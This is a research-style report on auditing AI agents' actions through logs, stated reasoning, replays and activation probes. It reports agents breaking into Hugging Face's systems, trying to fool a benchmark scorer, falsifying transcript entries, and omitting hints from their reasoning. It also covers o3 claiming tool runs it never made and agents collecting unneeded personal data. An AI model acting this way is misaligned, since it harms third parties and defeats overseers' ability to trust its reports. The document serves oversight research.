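In full runs from conversation to action, agents took an unauthorized action in 16.9% of cases. When the scaffold stored each memory with a label for its source, that rate fell to zero, and completion of legitimate tasks stayed at about 40%. The same labels would help an auditor. If an agent sent an email to an address that had entered the customer's file from an uploaded letter, a log of tool calls would show only that the email went to an address in the file. The label would let the auditor trace the address back to the letter.

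### Deleted text in the server's cache

The exact input to a model does not always include all the text that affected its output, as Zhang and Yang (2026) found in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*. The server often stores some of the model's activations in a key-value cache to avoid processing the same text again. If an application rejects a proposed step and deletes it from the conversation but keeps the session's cache, the model's next output can still depend on the deleted text.

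The experiment worked as follows.

1. An agent had to send a sensitive document, and its instructions authorized only one recipient, the finance desk.
2. It read some text that named an attacker's address.
3. The application rejected that step and removed it from the conversation.
4. The agent then chose a recipient, once with the old cache and once with a cache rebuilt from the remaining conversation. The new text it received was identical both times.

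Zhang and Yang ran this on seven open-weight models, with three ways of delivering the text and three strengths of wording, for a total of 63 cases. The document went to the attacker in 25 cases with the old cache and in none with the rebuilt cache. In seven of the 25, the deleted text had only mentioned a recipient, without any command. Two models failed in all nine of their cases, and three failed in none.

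The failure occurs only in sessions that keep their cache after a step is rejected. Caches that reuse computation only for text present in the new request are not affected, and Zhang and Yang listed the hidden caches of commercial providers as unknown. The models tested had between 3.8 and 36 billion parameters, so the result gives little evidence of how a leading commercial model would respond. Where the failure occurs, a log of only the last request would mislead an auditor, because the address that determined the recipient does not appear in it. The log also needs to include the rejected step and an identifier for the cache.

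### The 240-run experiment

Shah and Kathrotia propose that the scaffold write a hash-chained record at every state transfer. Each record identifies the input and output text, its source, the checks that ran, and any approval in force. Long texts stay in a separate store, and the record holds only their hashes and locations. The records average 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers produces about half a megabyte, excluding the texts.

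To test this, they built a program that writes such records and ran it on 240 multi-step sequences. Half of the sequences had no fault, and the rest had one fault each, with 20 sequences for each of six kinds of fault. These kinds included a dropped instruction, an inflated memory, an approval used twice and an incomplete rollback.

| What the log contains | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
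|---|---|---|---|
| Standard trace of model and tool activity | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, fixed checks | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Only 20 of the 120 faults could be detected from the log of tool calls, compared with 118 (98.3%) from the full record. Most of the difference was to be expected, because Shah and Kathrotia built the logging system and also chose the faults, most of which happen in places that a log of tool calls doesn't cover. The runs were controlled sequences rather than live work by deployed agents, so the 98.3% rate doesn't predict how many faults would be detected in an investigation where nobody knows what kind of fault to look for.

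The share of faulty steps identified fell from 98.3% to 48.3% when the links between input and output text were removed from the record, and to 65.0% when the approval and cache identifiers were removed. A team that can't record everything might therefore start with the source of each piece of text.

### Data the agent collected but never mentioned

Even a plain log of tool calls can reveal things that an agent's answers don't. In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents 1,182 ordinary tasks with synthetic records and no attacker. They had decided beforehand which data each task required, and they searched the tool results for personal information outside that scope.

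In one case, an agent had to check the status of Sarah Kim's loan application. Its search also returned the file of another applicant, Omar Hassan, which showed that his immigration status was unclear. The agent left this out of its first answer but disclosed it when asked a follow-up question.

All ten agents collected data they didn't need. The smallest Llama model did so in 6.77% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 51.95%. In roughly two thirds of those Claude Sonnet 4 cases, the main answer did not disclose the unneeded data, so a reviewer who read only the answers would have missed that it was collected. Agents that completed more tasks tended to collect more unneeded data, though GPT-5.1 completed 85.70% of its tasks and overcollected in only 20.56%.

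These rates depend on what Zhang and colleagues chose to allow. They excluded anything useful only for confirmation or extra context, some of which a bank might allow. They also designed the cases to offer tempting data, so the rates may be higher than in ordinary use. A privacy instruction in the prompt lowered the rate for all five agents tested with it, but by less than half for each.

The refund assistant could do the same, since `get_order` can read any customer's order. The shop could search its log for lookups of orders that don't belong to the customer in the chat. But the log would then contain another copy of data the assistant should never have fetched. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping full texts in an encrypted or access-restricted store and using keyed hashes for identifiers in the log. Detailed logs still conflict with the principle of collecting as little personal data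 as possible, and Nian and colleagues don't resolve this conflict.

### Records that only the provider has

The shop can log every message it sends to the model provider and everything it receives in return. The processing in between happens on the provider's servers.

| Event | What the shop can log | What may exist only at the provider |
|---|---|---|
| A web search run by the provider | The search and result blocks in the response | Steps the response doesn't include |
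| Compaction run by the provider | The conversation before compaction, and the summary if the provider returns it | The summary, if the provider doesn't return it in readable form |
| Reuse of a cache | That it sent a request | Which earlier text the cache came from |
| An email sent through the mail company | The arguments and the reply | What the mail company's code did |

Compaction is the most awkward of these for the shop. Anthropic's API, for example, can automatically compact a conversation when it passes a set number of tokens. If the shop receives a readable summary, it can check whether the summary includes the customer's instructions. Otherwise, it could do the compaction in its own scaffold, but it would then have more code to maintain.

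The cache is harder to check from outside. Shah and Kathrotia advise developers to record that its state is unknown. After a rejected step, the scaffold should resend the whole conversation without relying on anything stored at the provider.

Nian and colleagues tested a method for cases where the logs are missing. It adds a faint statistical pattern to each model instance's choice of words, so that an auditor with the key can work out which instance wrote which part of a text. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82–87% of tokens correctly. In a harsher test that removed all agent identifiers, accuracy was 22–24%. The pattern has to be added as the model writes, so the shop could not add it after an incident, and the method would not recover the arguments of a lost tool call.

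### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires some logging for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The refund assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

| Article | Who has the duty | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, when they design the system | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
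| 19 | Providers | They keep the automatic logs under their control for a suitable period, at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers, meaning organisations that use the system | They keep the automatic logs under their control for a suitable period, at least six months |

Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the six-month minimum. The duties were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as machinery.

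Article 12 describes what the logs are for, including finding risks and monitoring the system in use, but it specifies minimum fields only for remote biometric identification. A company could therefore keep extensive logs for six months and still lack the field needed to tell whether its system broke a particular rule. There may also be gaps where a third company holds part of the record, because the requirement covers only logs "under their control".

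### What came before a call

Suppose the shop's log is complete, including every summary, memory and cache identifier. It shows a refund for headphones on day 45, outside the 30-day window. Before issuing the refund, the model had read the returns page, the delivery date, a message in which the customer said she had been in hospital, and a stored note that she was a loyal customer. The model may have made an exception because the customer had been in hospital, given weight to the note, or subtracted the dates incorrectly, and the log could be the same in all three cases.

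Shah and Kathrotia say their records reconstruct the "causal chain from observation to action". An investigator can use the records to trace a piece of text from a web page through a memory into the context of a later call, and to rule out text that never reached the model. But text in the context may have had no effect on what the model wrote.

In the inbox experiment, whether the user's instruction survived compaction did not fully determine whether the agent deleted emails. The agent deleted nothing in 47 of the 75 sessions where compaction dropped the instruction, and it deleted emails in two of the 25 where the instruction survived.

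## Does the model's stated reasoning explain its tool calls?

The log of the day-45 refund is consistent with three explanations, but the model may have written one of them down. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. Suppose the refund assistant wrote "45 days is outside the window, but she was in hospital, so an exception is fair" before its `issue_refund` call. That sentence would support one of the explanations without proving it.

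That sentence could mislead the shop in two ways. It may leave out something that affected the decision, such as the stored note calling her a loyal customer, without which the model might have refused. Or the model may have been going to pay anyway and written a reason that fit.

Both are possible because the reasoning is only one part of the context the model uses to produce a call. The note can influence the call directly, without leaving any trace in the reasoning.

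### The hint test

Researchers usually test for omissions by planting a hint.

1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks it is C.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. They check whether the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

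The result is a rate:

$$\text{acknowledgement rate}=\frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer that mention the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

Models vary from run to run, so some switches happen by chance. In an invented example, the shop replays the day-45 case 100 times without the loyalty note and 100 times with it. The assistant pays 20 times without the note and 70 times with it, so the note presumably accounts for about 50 of the 70 payments. If the reasoning mentions the note in only 10 of the 70, then it doesn't mention the note in at least 40 of the payments the note caused, though the shop can't tell which payments those are.

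In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) ran the test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 with six kinds of hint. Some were innocent, such as an answer suggested by the user. Others gave the model a chance to cheat, for example by leaving the expected answer in what looked like grading code. When the models used a hint, Claude's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and R1's 39%. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites the study as giving a figure under 20%, which was true of many individual combinations of model and hint but not of these averages.

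Chen and colleagues also trained a model in six environments that rewarded the hinted answer even though it was wrong. The model learned to exploit the hints almost every time, but in five of the six environments its reasoning mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases. This is the more worrying finding for agents, because their training also rewards outcomes.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) is a larger test, covering 12 open-weight reasoning models and 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answer. It checks the model's thinking and its visible answer separately.

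| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the thinking only | 55.4% |
| In both (the remainder) | 32.3% |
| In the answer only | 0.5% |
| Nowhere | 11.8% |

By these figures, the thinking acknowledged the hint in 87.7% of cases, against 25% and 39% in Anthropic's study. The models and hints differ, and newer models may well disclose hints more often, but the rates also depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. If a model writes "the metadata says C, but I'll work it out myself" and then answers C, a lenient grader will count a mention, although the account is false. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) is mainly about this dependence on the grading classifier. I would therefore not read the gap between the two studies as progress over time. The finding that acknowledgements appear far more often in the thinking than in the answer is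 more reliable, because the same graders assessed both.

### Reasoning before a tool call

In an agent, a hint can reach the model through the question, a tool result, a memory or the system prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) reports that faithfulness depends on where and how a cue about someone's preference is delivered. A faithfulness rate measured with hints in exam questions may therefore be a poor guide to whether the stated reasoning of the shop's agent would reflect the influence of a loyalty note in the customer's file.

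*Mind the GAP* defines a signal for tool calls, Risk-Acknowledged Departure, which marks runs where the model's reasoning explicitly mentions a risk and the model makes a forbidden call anyway. In the shop example, it would flag a run in which the assistant wrote that a refund broke the rules and then issued it. The signal doesn't require a second model to grade the run, but it works only for models that expose their reasoning. It also finds risk language by matching text patterns, so it would probably miss reasoning such as "She's at day 45, let's help her out."

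The signal also misses forbidden calls that the model made without writing about the risk. When a run has no match, the model may not have recognized the problem, or it may have recognized it and not mentioned it.

### Reasons written to fit

It is harder to show that a model settled on its answer before writing its reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tries to decode answers the model has already committed to, which requires access to its activations. Another method is to switch the reasoning off and see whether the behaviour changes.

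*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested four models that had to judge sources. The models responded to whether a source's methodology sounded respectable, but hardly at all to whether its statistics were possible. For every model, the score for sources with impossible statistics stayed within 0.03 of the score for sources with valid ones, whether or not the model reasoned first. The weakness was there before the reasoning began, and the reasoning did not correct it. If the refund assistant has the same weakness, it might accept a planted page because it is written like a policy, and then produce several sensible-looking sentences based on it.

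Reasoning can also go wrong when nobody has planted anything. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), looked for solutions to hard mathematics problems in which the model took a plainly illogical step and presented it as valid. They then asked the same models, in a separate chat, to find illogical steps in those solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking flagged all 13 of its solutions that people had confirmed as faulty. Arcuschin and colleagues take this as a sign that the strongest models knew they were being illogical. The evidence is weak, because the same model also flagged 40 of its other 56 solutions. DeepSeek R1 flagged both of its confirmed faulty solutions and only 34 of its other 170, but two confirmed cases are too few to show much.

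### When a task needs the reasoning

In the hint test, a model can easily leave the hint out of its stated reasoning, because using a hint such as "the answer is C" takes no intermediate steps that it would need to write down. But on a hard enough task, the model should have to reason in text, because a single forward pass can do only a limited amount of computation.

Sydney Von Arx and Amy Deng of METR tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). They replaced the simple hints with ones that the model had to work through before it could use them, and the written reasoning then nearly always included that work. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions, because those hints gave the models the answer and they did not need to reason their way to it.

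How much the shop can learn from the stated reasoning therefore depends on how much thought the decision takes. Comparing 45 days with 30 takes very little, and so does giving weight to the word "loyal" in the note. If the reasoning doesn't mention the note, that is poor evidence that the note had no effect. Spreading improper refunds across a dozen orders to stay under the limit would take planning, and the plan would be much harder to keep out of the text.

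Reading a model's reasoning has also exposed real misconduct, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. In a 2025 experiment at OpenAI, a monitoring model that could read an agent's reasoning caught considerably more cheating on coding tasks than one that saw only the agent's actions. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI says such monitoring has helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour, and several of them co-authored a 2025 paper that called it valuable but "fragile".

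### The attack on Hugging Face

A security breach in July 2026 tested what a model's reasoning can add to a log. AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its records, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports, but it did not know which model was behind them. OpenAI, which had been testing the agents on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym, then disclosed that they were its own.

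The first explanation of the agents' motive came in late July, when Fortune (2026) reported that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the benchmark, and that they might not even have considered this cheating. That was a reasonable reading of their actions, because an agent that is failing a benchmark and breaks into a place where answers might be stored is probably looking for them.

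Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws on two collections:

- more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another on an improvised message board
- about 1,300 transcripts of single agents, with their raw reasoning

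OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% were instances of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

Each agent had to exploit a program through one specified flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proved it had succeeded. This was impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the programs. Within hours, agents on the board had found a way to work out the flags without exploiting anything, and they could have submitted them for full marks.

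The agents already had the answers, but they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained the wrong way. They got this idea from the paper that introduced the benchmark, though OpenAI's version ran no such check. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to learn about and fool a scorer that did not exist in the form they imagined, and they hoped to find clues about it at Hugging Face. A record of their commands would show them breaking into another company's servers even though they had the answers. The false belief that explains this appears in their messages and reasoning.

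The reasoning also explains why one agent did not send an email. The agent considered asking the owner of a private dataset for access and asked the board for consent, but gave up the idea after another agent vetoed the email as social engineering. A log of tool calls would contain no email and no record of why it wasn't sent.

### How firm is the finding about motives?

METR concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding the scorer, not by stealing answer keys. To examine motives, it had GPT-5.6 Sol tag the reasons that appeared in the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several tags.

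| Apparent reason for joining | Agents, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer tag was applied to 97 of the 100 agents, but that does not establish that the scorer was the chief motive, because at least 86 agents must have had both of the top two tags. The ranking comes from a further judgement by Sol, which named the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR thinks these two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want someone else's transcript to see how the scorer had treated it.

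METR also did not have time to check the tags in detail. It found that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, and Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR says it could not rule out that Sol misrepresented some of what it read.

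Other evidence agrees with the tags, though. Many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution, and they had spent two days on ways to deceive the scorer before the attack grew out of that work. One agent that had coordinated much of it seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once others found no link to the benchmark's machinery. This evidence comes from messages and actions, so it doesn't depend on Sol's classification of motives, although METR also relied on Sol to find much of it.

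I am highly confident that most of these agents wanted information about the scorer, but much less confident in the 60 to 30 split. Some agents had no clear plan. One that became a leading coordinator reasoned that old logs "could have novel exploration" and that it had plenty of budget left.

Nobody has tested the explanation with a version of the hint test. An experimenter could tell fresh agents that no scorer will read their transcripts and see whether they still attack. METR could not query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access.

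### What the agents knew

The reasoning indicates that some agents knew they were doing something wrong. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside its intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent declined to take part. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

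An agent's statement that it is breaking the rules is stronger evidence than a favourable account of itself would be, because an attempt to look good would not explain it.

What the reasoning leaves out is harder to interpret. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but METR found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people. The agents may have had little inclination to hide from people, or the inclination may not have appeared in the text. They may also have been open because they mistakenly thought no one would read their reasoning, and might write differently if they expected a reader. While considering how to falsify the evidence of its actions, one agent wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" METR suspects that OpenAI's practice of not training on the reasoning taught the models to write it without regard to who reads it.

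Some of the reasoning was hard to understand even with full access because it was clipped and full of private abbreviations. METR marks several places where it was unsure what an agent meant.

In its own technical report, published the same day, OpenAI traces the agents' unexpected communication back to May and dates an outage caused by their activity to early July, before the intrusion. It describes the agents' conduct as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks and agrees with METR that an internal research model was mainly responsible. OpenAI drew partly on METR's investigation, so the two accounts aren't fully independent, and METR did not check OpenAI's claims.

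The technical report also admits that OpenAI missed several warning signs in the preceding weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Even a company that has its agents' complete reasoning can learn of an attack from the victim if nobody reads that reasoning in time. In August, OpenAI announced that it would expand its chain-of-thought monitoring.

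### Tools the model never ran

A model can also give a false account of its actions. In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce published a study of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3, which had no tool for running code but often told users that it had run some. In one conversation, it claimed to have done a calculation on a laptop "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the numbers into its answer. In another, a user asked for a large prime number, and o3 said it had generated and tested one with a program. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, o3 blamed a copying error.

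Transluce suggested several causes. Training that rewards correct answers may teach a model to sound as if it had checked. The software may also remove the model's earlier reasoning from the context before the next turn. If a user then asks how the model got a number, it may invent a plausible method because it no longer has that reasoning.

Only the scaffold runs tools, so its log can show whether the assistant made a check it claims to have made. If the assistant emails a customer "I checked with the warehouse and your parcel has arrived", the log must contain an earlier call that could have returned that information for the claim to be true, and the shop can look for that call.

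1. Find each statement in which the assistant claims to have done something.
2. Search the log for a matching call that the scaffold ran before the statement.
3. Compare the result of that call with the claim.

The refund assistant has no warehouse tool, so its claim to have contacted the warehouse is false, and we can tell this without interpreting the model's reasoning. The statement "I have refunded $89" is true only if the payment provider accepted an `issue_refund` call for $89. If the scaffold held the call for an employee to review, the statement is false even though the model wrote the call.

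The log doesn't show whether the model drew the right conclusion from a real result. One of METR's analysis agents reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. A log could show whether the agent opened both sets, but someone would have to compare the transcripts to discover that the differences weren't there.

The model must also be unable to alter the log. In the Hugging Face incident, METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, in which an agent had replaced a real command or output with a false one. All the cases METR noticed were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. These agents could run arbitrary code close to the software that recorded their actions. The refund assistant has four narrow tools and no shell, so it has no comparable way to alter its record. The payment provider also keeps a separate record.

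### Who can read the reasoning

Most of what METR learned came from raw reasoning, which few outsiders see. For intellectual property reasons, OpenAI let METR publish only thirty raw excerpts, so METR paraphrased others. Many products show users only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it. OpenAI has withheld its models' raw reasoning from users since it released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024.

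The results of *Why Models Know But Don't Say* give an idea of how much information an auditor loses this way. An auditor who could read the thinking would have found an acknowledgement of the hint in 87.7% of the cases, compared with 32.8% for one who saw only the answers. A summary presumably falls in between, depending on what it keeps. It also adds another generated text between the auditor and the computation, and like compaction, it can drop the one clause that mattered.

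A shop that uses a provider's model should therefore record whether each stored explanation is raw reasoning, a summary or part of the final answer. The provider may know more. OpenAI, for example, monitors all tool-using runs in its external deployment of GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour. But providers look for serious misconduct by their models and are unlikely to investigate why one customer got an $89 refund on day 45.

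Even the provider may be becoming less able to monitor a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported in September that Astra's reasoning was less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly in tests that pushed the model to evade its monitors. Several AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking OpenAI's design choices further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable.

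## Can experiments or the model's internals explain its choices?

When the log and the stated reasoning don't show why a model made a tool call, an auditor can run experiments. Anyone who can send text to the model can change one part of that text and count how often the calls change. Someone who also has the weights can examine or alter the activations behind a call.

### Replaying a refund

Suppose the refund assistant paid $75 for a microphone on day 33, three days after the return window closed. The customer had written angrily, and the shop wonders whether her tone helped. The log holds everything the model had read just before the `issue_refund` call, so the auditor can rebuild that context and write a second version in which she gives the same facts in neutral words. A short program then runs both versions in random order:

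```python
versions = ["angry"] * 100 + ["neutral"] * 100
random.shuffle(versions)
for v in versions:
    call = model.next_call(context[v])    # the program pays nothing
    refunds[v] += (call.name == "issue_refund")
```

With invented numbers, the model writes a refund call in 62 of the 100 angry runs and 41 of the 100 neutral ones. The difference and its 95% interval are

$$0.62-0.41\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.62\times0.38}{100}+\frac{0.41\times0.59}{100}}\;\approx\;0.21\pm0.14$$

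or 21 points, with an interval of about 7 to 35. To narrow the interval to 5 points either way, the auditor would need about 730 runs of each version.

The two contexts differ only in the customer's wording, so the wording caused the difference in frequency. This holds for these two messages. The angry one may also be longer or more insistent, so the auditor should repeat the test with several pairs before blaming anger in general. (The removal tests for retrieved passages follow the same logic.)

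The experiment can't show why the model granted the one refund under audit. The model also granted refunds in 41 neutral runs, so it might have paid this customer whatever her tone. If each angry run had a neutral twin with the same random draws, the chance that her tone made the difference would be the share of the 62 angry refunds whose twin ended without one. If anger never prevents a refund, that share is 21 of 62, or 34%. If anger does prevent some refunds, it must cause more of the others to produce the same totals, so the share is higher. It can't exceed 59 of 62, or 95%, because only 59 neutral runs ended without a refund. The chance could therefore be anywhere from 34% to 95%, even before allowing for sampling error.

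The auditor needs hundreds of replays because a model usually draws each token at random from its probabilities. Making it always take the most likely token would remove most of the variation, but would test a setting that the shop doesn't use.

Tool results change too. If the assistant called `get_order` again today, the result would show that the shop had already refunded the microphone, so the auditor has to supply the recorded result. If the replay starts earlier and the model writes a new search, the log may contain no result for it. Starting just before the refund avoids this problem but misses any effect that the customer's tone had on the earlier calls. In the neutral version, the auditor should also remove any earlier reasoning that mentions her anger, because the model would otherwise still read about it.

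A provider may also update the model without notice. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues encountered this in *BiasBusters* (2025), a study of how models choose among tools. Their DeepSeek results varied strangely, and they found that one run had followed an unannounced update, so they repeated all the DeepSeek runs on one model version. Shuffling the two versions, as the program above does, spreads the effect of an update across both. But if the provider has retired the original model, the replay can only show how its successor behaves.

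### Choosing among tools that do the same job

If several tools have the same function, their names, descriptions and order should not affect which one a model picks. Blankenstein and colleagues tested this on seven models with ten groups of five interchangeable services, such as five weather services, and 100 requests per group. They ran each request five times and rotated the list so that every service came first once.

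They scored bias by comparing each service's share *P*ᵢ of the choices with an equal share:

$$\delta=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left|P_i-\frac{1}{5}\right|$$

Even choices give 0, and a model that always picks the same service gets 0.8. The same formula applied to places in the list measures bias toward position. These are the averages for five of the models:

| Model | Bias toward particular services | Bias toward position |
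|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Blankenstein and colleagues could only partly explain these preferences. Similarity between the request and a tool's description predicted the choices best, but a regression on seven features of the tools left more than 60% of the variation unexplained. Training can also create a preference. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B further on text full of one service's name and description, that service's share of selections rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. An auditor could measure such a preference by replay but would not find its cause in the context.

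The study also tested a way to take this choice away from the model. A second model lists the tools that could do the job, and code picks one at random. The lists included 89% of the suitable tools and almost no unsuitable ones.

Those seven models are now old, but Li, Qiao and Gao tested five newer ones in August and September 2026 for *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026): GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. They started from records of 367,174 tools on public Model Context Protocol registries, where tools with the same name often take different arguments. For example, the 169 tools named `send_email` had 78 different sets of parameters. For each of five tasks, they wrote tools that differed in a single respect, balanced the order of the tools, and gave the models 50 requests.

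Small changes to a parameter could matter a great deal. In these tests, each of the five models chose between two email tools, and the ranges cover all five models.

| Difference in one of the two tools | How often models chose that tool |
|---|---|
| Parameter `to` renamed `receiver` | 35–51% |
| Parameter `to` renamed `recipient_id` | 1–10% |
| Extra optional `cc` field, no copy requested | 45–63% |
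| Extra optional `cc` field, copy requested | 100% |

Li and colleagues think `recipient_id` suggests an internal identifier, while the requests gave email addresses. The drop vanished when they gave both tools the same description of that field, which fits their explanation. But they note that they measured the models' behaviour, not how the models decide.

A statistical model separated the effects of wording from those of position. With three tools to choose from, the median coefficient among effects distinguishable from zero was 3.82 for parameters, which multiplies the odds of choosing one tool over another by about 46 (*e*^3.82), and 1.48 for the server's name, which multiplies them by about 4. The tool's own name rarely had a detectable effect. When two tools for placing an order differed only in a name, all five models picked the first one listed in 92–100% of trials.

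Blankenstein and colleagues had found that descriptions mattered most and parameters least. The two results needn't conflict, because Blankenstein's team scrambled only the text describing the parameters, whereas Li and colleagues changed the parameters' names and structure.

Each of the refund assistant's tools has a different function, so these results are only weak evidence about whether it will search the policy before it pays a refund. In the `cc` test, the models chose the tool that met a clear task requirement even when it was listed second. Li and colleagues also switched off or minimized the models' reasoning, which may have increased the effect of position. But the shop can easily shuffle its four tool descriptions and count how often the assistant searches first. If the order matters, the shop can fix the problem by forcing the search in code.

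### Predicting a call from activations

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something about a model from its activations. They record activations *x* from many runs, label each run as ending in a call or not, and fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

$$p(\text{call})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

comes close to 1 for the runs with a call and close to 0 for the others. They then test the probe on runs that it wasn't trained on.

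In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The probes predicted whether a model would call any tool, using activations from before it wrote its first word of reasoning. On two benchmarks, given one random run with a tool call and one without, the probes scored the run with the call higher more than 90% of the time. The prediction made before the reasoning agreed with the one made after it in over 80% of cases. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports a correlation of at least 0.4 between prediction and action across many layers of nearly every model tested.

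In the shop, a probe for `issue_refund` could show that the model was already likely to issue the refund before it wrote any reasons. That would be a reason to distrust its written explanation, though the probe wouldn't show what had made the refund likely.

A probe may also predict a tool call well before the model has decided to make it. If a customer asks where her parcel is, anyone who reads her message can guess that the assistant will call `get_order`. The activations contain information about the message, so the probe may only be detecting the topic of the request. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*. A separate program given only the request identified the tool it needed about as well as they could from the model's activations.

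### Changing activations to test a cause

To find out whether an activation pattern affects a call, researchers change the pattern and let the model continue. Wu and colleagues did this for the choice among tools. For each tool, they took two or three example requests, recorded the activations at the last token of the input, and averaged them into a "tool vector". To move the model from tool *a* to tool *b*, they added part of the difference between the two vectors to the activations *h* of a new request:

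$$h'=h+\alpha\,(\bar h_b-\bar h_a)$$

This example illustrates the method with invented vectors of two numbers each. The tool vectors are (4, 1) for `issue_refund` and (1, 3) for `search_policy`, and α is 0.7.

| Activations | Cosine with `issue_refund` | Cosine with `search_policy` | Predicted call |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2), before the change | 0.94 | 0.79 | `issue_refund` |
| (0.9, 3.4), after the change | 0.48 | 1.00 | `search_policy` |

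The main experiment used eight open-weight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters and 15 invented tools, giving 210 ordered pairs. The change switched the call to the intended tool in 56–78% of pairs, depending on the model. Without it, the models named that tool in at most 1% of pairs, and random vectors of the same length switched at most three of the 210. On ToolBench, a benchmark of real services, the success rate was only 23–37%.

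Such a result might occur merely because the added vector raises the score of the tool's name in the output. Wu and colleagues compared their vectors with ones built to raise that score. The name-raising vectors worked at least as well in the last layer, but the tool vectors switched more calls in the middle layers of the three models they examined closely. Part of the choice therefore probably happens before the model selects its words.

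The method never switched calls between near-synonyms such as `send_email` and `send_message`, and attempts to control the value of an argument failed. In the shop, a refund call can name the right tool and still have the wrong amount, so the second failure would rule out many of the cases an auditor cares about. The tests covered only single requests, not the long loops in which agents work.

The same vectors modestly predict mistakes. A call is more likely to be wrong when the request is about equally close to two tools. Wu and colleagues used this to score risk in four models. When they paired a random wrong call with a random correct one, the wrong call had the higher risk score 61–78% of the time. Each model made only 13 to 61 errors, too few to set a threshold for blocking calls.

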